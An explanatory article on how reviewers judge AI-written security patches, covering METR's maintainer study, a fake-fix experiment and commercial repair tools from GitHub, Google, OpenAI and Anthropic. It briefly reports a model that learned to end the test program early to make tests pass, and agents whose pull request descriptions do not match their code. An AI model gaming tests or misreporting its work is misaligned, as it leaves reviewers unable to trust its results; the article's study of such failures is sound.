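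A tool can also misidentify where a bug is. Django has two functions called `urlize`, one of which is only a wrapper for the other. The bug report didn't say which one was faulty, and AutoCodeSherpa built its conditions around the wrapper. The conditions therefore described something that happens whenever the bug occurs, but not its cause.

Some flaws are also hard to demonstrate. A sanitizer can detect an illegal memory access without knowing the program's purpose, but path traversal causes no crash, so whoever writes the exploit has to know that a file such as `config.ini` is secret. If a server protects its stored passwords with an outdated method, no single request will show it. In such cases the reviewer has to rely on the code and the argument for the change.

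### What maintainers rejected after the tests had passed

METR studied how far patches that pass tests fall short of being mergeable. Four maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The patches were by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31. METR put each patch in a private copy of the project on GitHub, and the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

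To adjust for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, but on average rated them as 90% of the way to a mergeable patch. After METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, agents still scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus passed maintainer review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality instead of failing the tests. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models. The gap between passing the tests and passing maintainer review is therefore partly due to style, which no exploit or property-based test would detect.

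Passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was ready, but failing them was strong evidence that it wasn't. The 31 failed patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one of them. AutoCodeSherpa's results show a similar asymmetry.

The agents in the study had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which METR gives as a reason not to read the result as a ceiling on their ability. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. They still rejected many. Because all the maintainers were told this, the study can't show how many more patches they would have rejected otherwise.

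### Hidden exploits and people's own fixes

Reviewers and programmers also tend to work towards the tests they can see. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for an experiment that measures this. Participants repair vulnerable Python programs from open-source projects, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a language model. They can run a visible set of tests as often as they like, including security tests for one known exploit. After they submit, the system runs hidden tests with other exploits for the same flaw, without showing them the result. Biolo and colleagues checked that known correct patches pass the hidden tests and that the original code fails them.

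They call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. In the download application, the visible security test might request `../config.ini`, and the hidden ones might request `/srv/app/config.ini` and a file in `uploads_private`. All three wrong patches would pass the visible security test. The prefix patch and the `../` filter would each fail a hidden one. The slash patch would block every attack and fail only if a functional test requested a file in a subfolder.

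Each participant repairs two programs by hand and two with a model, and every program comes up in both conditions. This way, a difference between the conditions can't simply reflect who was more skilled or which program was easier. Biolo and colleagues expect the model to make people faster but to produce more fake fixes. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, who used GPT-4o mini and had 20 minutes per program, people were faster with the model, at 13.8 minutes on average against 15.6 by hand. The fake fixes, however, pointed the other way:

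| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed the functional and all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

Two fake fixes are too few to support any conclusion. If they had been spread at random across the 32 submissions, both would have been in the manual condition about one time in four. It is more worrying that participants said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, relied on the model and hardly verified its output. Some also noticed that they could make the visible tests pass by changing a single line.

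The main study is to recruit 60 freelance developers, give them 30 minutes per program and offer newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Biolo and colleagues don't appear to have published its results by early October 2026. The study will measure how well people write patches with a model's help, not how well they review finished ones. But the hidden exploits would also suit a study of reviewers, because researchers could use them to identify wrong patches without relying on the original developers' fix as the standard.

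### Tests for effect, prose for intent and scope

Maintainers already ask for both tests and explanations. METR had to tell its maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect in a pull request. AutoCodeSherpa describes a case in which GitHub's Copilot agent proposed a fix to .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and the lead developer asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" A test could show that the situation no longer arises, but not what caused it. When a machine finds a vulnerability, maintainers also need to know whether the flaw is real. A working exploit is much better evidence of that than a description, because models often describe flaws in safe code.

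This suggests a division of labour. Tests and exploits should carry the claims about what the patch does when run, because a reviewer can check those without trusting anyone. Prose should state what the program is meant to do, why the bug arose, and how far the fix and its tests reach. For the download fix, that could be:

> `read_upload` should serve every file in the upload folder and its subfolders, and no others. The old code never checked where the joined path led. `test_boundary` fails on the old code at `../config.ini` and passes now. The test does not cover folders that change during a download, and the patch does not change the function that serves thumbnails.

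A maintainer can judge the short sentence about intent from their knowledge of the project, without running anything. They can also compare it with the rule in the test. A maintainer who read that no other file should be served might notice that `startswith(UPLOADS)` is a poor way to check this. The last sentence shows them where to look next, which is more useful than an assurance that the bug is completely resolved.

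AutoCodeSherpa's results support this division. Of the 140 wrong patches that got through, 87 did because the tests lacked information about intent or scope. Better tests could have caught most of the other 53. According to the researchers, the projects' existing tests might have caught 11 of the 87, but for the rest somebody would have needed to write down what the program should do first.

A wrong patch can pass every test, so a report that all tests pass can make reviewers more willing to accept a patch without helping them judge whether it is correct. Reviewers learn more from seeing that the same test fails on the old code, and more still if someone other than the patch's author wrote the test. The project's own systems should also run the test, since an agent's statement that tests passed doesn't prove that they did. Biolo and colleagues cite a training run in which a model that had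 to make all tests pass learned to end the test program early instead.

The argument for this division is based on what each kind of evidence can establish. It still needs to be tested in an experiment where reviewers see patches with a rationale, a test, both or neither. The experiment proposed in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* includes a rationale but no condition with only a test. AutoSD's logs combined a model's reasoning with real debugger values, so the study by Kang and colleagues can't separate their effects either.

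## How commercial fix tools explain their patches

Commercial repair tools differ in how much prose and test evidence they show a reviewer. GitHub puts a paragraph beside the patch, Google replays an attack, OpenAI attaches logs and tests, and Anthropic writes a structured report on the flaw. All of these products changed during 2026, and several are still previews, so the descriptions here include dates.

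### GitHub Copilot Autofix

Copilot Autofix suggests fixes for alerts from CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner. GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) introduced the tool's design, which has changed little since. The developer sees an explanation of the suggested fix and a preview of the code, and can accept, edit or dismiss the suggestion. GitHub now enables the feature by default in every repository that uses CodeQL, and it is free in public ones, so developers can receive these explanations without asking for them.

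According to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, as it stood in August 2026, the model receives a prompt with four ingredients:

1. **The alert.** CodeQL supplies its description and the locations involved.
2. **Short pieces of code.** They surround the source, where untrusted data enters the program, the sink, where the program uses that data dangerously, and any other place that the alert mentions or the data passes through.
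3. **The top of each file involved.** GitHub sends roughly the first ten lines.
4. **The help text for the CodeQL rule.** This is the same for every project.

The model returns a code change and a description of the fix. In July 2026 the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, according to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*. GitHub displays the suggestion inline in the pull request or on the alert's page.

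The model writes the explanation along with the patch, from the same evidence. Nothing in the prompt comes from running the program, so any sentence about how the patched code behaves is a prediction. The prompt also contains little about the rest of the project. If another file had a tested function for confining paths to a folder, but the unsafe data never passed through that file, the model would be unlikely to use or mention the function.

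GitHub acknowledges that a fix can contain syntax errors, land in the wrong place, leave all or part of the vulnerability open, or introduce a new one. A fix can also add a fabricated software package, published under a name that a model is likely to generate, or change what the program does, because "the system has no understanding of the programmer's intent". The explanation has the same limitation. It can describe the security aim, which the rule's help text supplies, but the model has to guess which requests must still work.

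The specific limits that GitHub lists for Autofix all concern the suggested fix and the conditions for getting one, so none covers a false or incomplete explanation. A general warning about AI output does apply to explanations. It attributes overreliance on AI mainly to the difficulty of spotting mistakes, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong output. A developer who reads GitHub's page learns to check the diff and the added packages, but not which parts of the explanation to check most carefully.

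GitHub monitors the quality of the suggestions with more than 2,300 alerts from public repositories, chosen because tests cover the code in question. It merges every suggestion unedited and then checks four things:

- whether the alert has gone,
- whether the change caused new alerts,
- whether it contains syntax errors that the scanner can detect,
- whether any of the repository's tests gives a different result.

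GitHub also reads a sample of the successful suggestions. The procedure tests code well but does not cover the explanations. GitHub reports that "many" suggestions could be used unchanged but gives no proportion.

The results also describe the system in general, not the specific patch under review. GitHub withholds suggestions that fail its internal testing or in which the system has too little confidence, but reviewers see no score for the suggestions it does show. It advises developers to run the project's tests after committing the fix and to confirm that the alert has closed before merging. Reviewers therefore read the explanation before they have evidence that the patch works, and they get that evidence only if the project has tests for that code.

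### Copilot as an agent

GitHub has a different design in public preview, called agentic autofix. A developer assigns an alert to Copilot, and an agent explores the project beyond the affected file, writes a fix and checks it, for example by running CodeQL again. It repeats these steps before opening a pull request. The reviewer gets a title and description instead of a paragraph beside the alert.

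Here the agent has at least one observation about its own patch. But GitHub notes that the agent runs only the standard set of CodeQL rules, so it can't confirm fixes for alerts from a project's own rules or from the extended security set. Even a closed alert shows only that the scanner no longer recognises a dangerous pattern. For example, if the path rule accepted any check on the start of a resolved path, the prefix patch for the download function would close the alert.

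Copilot had the highest rate of pull request descriptions that didn't match the code among the five agents that Gong and colleagues studied, though those pull requests are more than a year old and many were probably unfinished. Reviewers of an agent's fix should still compare its list of changes with the diff, which takes less time than judging its rationale.

A reviewer cannot tell from the product name which design they are looking at. Microsoft also offers "Copilot Autofix" in Azure DevOps, its platform for managing code, but that version is an agent that opens a pull request. The agent was in limited preview.

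### Google CodeMender

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender as a research agent that would show people only patches that had passed automatic checks. Google turned it into a product in July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, *Now in preview*, 2026), and it was still in preview on 5 November (Help Net Security, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, 2026).

CodeMender works in three stages, which Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* calls find, verify and fix. A model scans the code for flaws, or the customer imports a list from another scanner. CodeMender then builds the program and tries to exploit each flaw. For a flaw that it has verified, Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* gives four steps:

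1. Generate a candidate patch.
2. Apply it to a copy of the code in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment on the customer's machine.
3. Build the project and run its unit tests.
4. Run the exploit again to confirm that it no longer works.

The patch appears as a diff in the developer's usual tools. A language model judges whether the patch disrupts existing functions, and a developer must approve it before it goes into the repository.

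The prefix patch, the `../` filter and the slash patch would all pass the last two steps, so only the judge or the developer could stop them. The judge might catch the slash patch, because it stops people from downloading files from subfolders. It is less likely to catch the prefix patch, which disrupts nothing. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel don't give an error rate for the judge, and Jin and Chen's experiment showed that models often reject correct code when asked to judge it.

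The quality of the evidence also depends on which models the customer can use, so two companies with the same flaw could get different evidence for it. Google's more powerful Gemini 4 models may refuse to write exploits, as a safety measure. If they do, CodeMender retries with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for security work, or with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash if the customer lacks access to Flash Cyber. Google recommends a security model for the verification stage, but only customers in its Fairwind Program can use one.

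Google deletes CodeMender's session data within seven days and does not keep findings and patches in a lasting database. This protects customers' code, but a maintainer who wonders a year later why a check exists will probably find the reason only if somebody copied it into the commit message.

### OpenAI Codex Security

OpenAI's security agent began in 2025 as a private beta called Aardvark. *Codex Security now in research preview* announced the agent's current name and a wider release. The agent first writes a threat model describing what the system does, what it trusts and where an attacker could get in. It then scans code changes against this model.

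As of June 2026, OpenAI's *FAQ* lists the parts of a finding: a description, the file and location, severity, root cause and a suggested remedy. The agent tries to reproduce each likely flaw in an isolated container. It attaches the commands, their output and the test results, and marks the finding as validated if the attempt succeeds. If the attempt fails, the finding stays "unvalidated" and the log shows what the agent tried. Reviewers can therefore see that evidence is missing, which a well-written description would otherwise hide.

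OpenAI's separate guide, *Fix and verify security findings*, covers the patch. Codex writes the smallest change it can, along with tests for the flaw. The code stays unchanged until a person reads and applies the diff. If the person then asks for verification, Codex repeats the original attack or the strongest available substitute, runs the new tests and the relevant existing ones, checks that legitimate use still works, and tries nearby ways around the fix. Codex does not close the finding. OpenAI tells the reviewer to decide after looking at the commands, the results and the "remaining proof gap", meaning what the checks have not established.

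Of the designs here, this one comes closest to using prose to explain what a fix is meant to do and tests to show what it does. OpenAI asks users who start a fix from the command line to supply the "expected invariant", a rule that must always hold, such as "no request may return a file outside the upload folder". Codex is supposed to ask before guessing such a rule. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that attacking a patch again after the repair made it somewhat more robust, which supports the checks for nearby bypasses.

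However, the same agent writes the patch, the tests and the bypass attempts, so a wrong idea of the flaw can affect all of them. OpenAI also describes an automated version in which one run scans a change, repairs every flaw it finds and checks the repairs. People then see the finding and the patch together at the final review. In the manual version, a person accepts the finding before any patch exists, so they may notice a false description before it shapes the code.

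### Anthropic's Claude Security

Anthropic's Claude Security was called Claude Code Security until it entered public beta on 30 April 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). In late November it was still in beta, for customers on the Enterprise plan. It emphasizes prose more than the other designs do. In June, Anthropic described the findings as written the way one engineer would explain a problem to another.

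The structure of that prose changed in October. Until then, each finding had a field for details, one for impact, an ordered list of reproduction steps and a recommended fix. The new version, in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, has these main text fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| What Claude found | The flaw and why it matters, sometimes with a diagram of the attack path |
| How to fix | Guidance on the repair |
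| Evidence | The files and lines that Claude cites, with the branch and commit it scanned |
| How the attack works | How an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw |
| Why Claude believes it | The exploit scenario, its preconditions and its impact |

The evidence field is an improvement because a reader can go straight to the cited lines. The reproduction steps, which let a reader test whether the attack works, no longer have their own field, although the account of the attack may include them. In April, Anthropic also said that every result came with a confidence rating. The October list has no field for a rating, and "Why Claude believes it" gives reasons instead. Those reasons can help if they state preconditions that a team can check. But they support only one side, and in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments made people more willing to accept wrong answers as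 well as right ones.

Claude re-examines each finding and tries to disprove it before a team sees it. Because the same family of models does both readings, the check could miss a mistake that the models make consistently, as MetaReJ did with Lang-12.

A model can't judge severity from the code alone, so teams can use the threat model to state how they deploy the program, who can reach it and which risks they accept. By Anthropic's criteria, the download flaw on a public website would rate High, not Critical, because an attacker can read files but not change them. If the passwords in `config.ini` also opened the database, the attacker could change data too and the rating should rise, but someone who knows the server has to supply that fact.

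The patch comes after the description. A "Fix" button opens a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for that vulnerability, or gives the user a prompt to copy into their own installation. Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, writes the finding, but the fix may come from any model the customer has. A weaker model can therefore receive a false sentence in the finding as an instruction, much like the false guidance in 1Password's experiment.

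Claude Security also re-checks open findings as the code changes, marks them as fixed when it judges that the flaw is gone, and reopens them if it finds the problem again. In Codex Security, a person decides whether a flaw is fixed. Automatic closing saves work, but if the model wrongly accepts the prefix patch, nobody has a reason to look at the download function again until a later scan finds the gap.

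### The designs compared

The table covers the designs as their makers described them between April and November 2026.

| | Copilot Autofix | Agentic autofix | CodeMender | Codex Security | Claude Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text comes | With the patch | After the patch | Before the patch | Before the patch, with test results after it | Before the patch |
| Basis of the text | Scanner alert, help text, pieces of code | Scanner alert, wider search of the code | Model's scan or imported alert, exploit attempt | Model's scan, threat model, attempt to reproduce the flaw | Model's scan, threat model |
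| Parts | Rationale, diff | Pull request with diff | Type and severity of the flaw, diff | Description, location, criticality, root cause, remedy, diff | Description, attack, cited lines, reasons, repair advice |
| Tests or exploits | None with the suggestion | The agent runs the scanner again | Exploit before and after the patch, build, unit tests | Reproduction log, new tests, bypass attempts | No separate field |
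| Confidence or gaps | General limits only | General limits only | Whether an exploit worked | Validated or not, remaining proof gap | Reasons for belief; a confidence rating in April |
| Check before review | Internal tests of the fix | Scanner | Tests, exploit, language model as judge | Attempt to reproduce the flaw | Claude re-examines the finding |
| How a reviewer can object | Edit or dismiss the suggestion | Edit or reject the pull request | Reject the diff, add context | Change the criticality, edit the threat model, keep the finding open | Dismiss the finding with a note, correct the threat model |

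As their makers describe them, none of the checks in the table compares a patch's rationale with the patch itself. Claude's second reading examines the flaw and comes before the fix, and CodeMender's judge assesses what the diff does to the program. An audit like the one in ExplainBench costs about five cents per explanation, so it would be a small addition to any of these products.

Reviewers also have few ways to object to a false sentence in an explanation, though they can reject the code or the finding. Anthropic comes closest to letting them correct the reasoning, because a user can tell Claude why a finding is wrong and ask it to update the threat model that guides later scans. Mistaken corrections last too, because dismissed findings do not come back in later scans. If somebody dismissed the download flaw as a false positive because "only staff use this page", the flaw would stay hidden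 after the page became public.

### The download fix in two designs

The following illustration is invented. Suppose Copilot Autofix and Codex Security both produce the prefix patch for `read_upload`, which lacks the separator. Copilot Autofix might show this text beside the diff:

> The file path depends on a value from the request, so a visitor could read files outside the upload folder. The fix resolves the path and checks that it begins with the upload folder's path before opening the file.

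Both sentences are true, and the reviewer can match them to the added lines in a few seconds and then accept, edit or dismiss the fix. The prompt would contain the function, the definition of `UPLOADS` at the top of the file and the rule's help text, but nothing about the `uploads_private` folder, which exists only on the server.

Codex Security would show the root cause and a log in which a request for `../config.ini` returns the passwords. After the reviewer applies the patch and asks for verification, the results might be these:

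| Check | Request | Result with the prefix patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | `../config.ini` | Refused |
| Legitimate use | `report.pdf` and `2026/report.pdf` | Served |
| Nearby bypass | `/srv/app/config.ini` | Refused |
| Nearby bypass | `../uploads_private/salaries.pdf` | Served, so the patch is wrong |

Only the last row shows that the patch is wrong, and it appears only if Codex creates a neighbouring folder for the test. Without that row, the reviewer sees three good results and may be more confident in the wrong patch than the short paragraph would have made them. The list is still useful because it shows exactly which requests Codex tried, so a reviewer can look for a missing kind of request and add it in a minute. The note on the remaining gap could prompt this if it read "no test with other folders next to the upload folder", but it would do harm if it read "no known gaps".

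### What the makers' figures measure

Most published figures are about finding flaws. OpenAI reported that Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. It also said that false positives fell by more than half during the beta. It did not give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%. One customer, the network equipment maker NETGEAR, called the findings "impressively clear and comprehensive", but this is little evidence that the patches were correct.

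Anthropic reports larger numbers. In October 2026, it said that thousands of organisations had found over a million vulnerabilities with Claude Security since April. *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, notes that this is Anthropic's own figure and that nobody has checked it independently. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) shows how much work such checking takes. In six months, Anthropic's models produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects, and people reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years.

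Some figures measure speed. Anthropic wrote in April that "time from scan to fix is the metric that matters", and quoted a customer who had closed vulnerabilities in minutes instead of days. Help Net Security quotes a manager at the French technology group Thales, who saw potential for CodeMender to cut the time for discovering vulnerabilities by over 95%. That figure came from an early evaluation and covers only discovery. The time to fix would also be short if a reviewer merged the prefix patch after reading two true sentences, so neither speed nor the number of accepted fixes shows that the fixes were correct.

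GitHub's test set is the most relevant of these measurements because GitHub uses it to evaluate finished fixes. But GitHub judges those fixes by the scanner and existing tests, and without a published success rate, customers can't estimate how many suggestions are wrong. Google Cloud says it publishes no formal evaluations of CodeMender by programming language and that results will vary outside the languages it covers by default.

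Independent researchers have tested some of the underlying models and agents outside the products. 1Password tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Shen and colleagues tested Codex, the agent that Codex Security builds on. Codex often stopped the exploit by patching code on the crash stack when the cause lay elsewhere. Those patches would all pass CodeMender's replay of the exploit, so only its other checks could reject them. Codex Security's search for bypasses might catch more of them, but Shen and colleagues didn't test that step. The products may therefore do better or worse than the models and agents did alone.

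Vendors could measure the effect of their explanations more easily than university researchers could, because they control what reviewers see. GitHub could hide the explanation for a random share of Autofix suggestions, record which suggestions developers accept, and test the accepted fixes against exploits the model never saw. Comparing how many wrong fixes developers accepted with and without the explanation would directly measure its effect in GitHub's own product, on real code and with reviewers who have a stake in the result.
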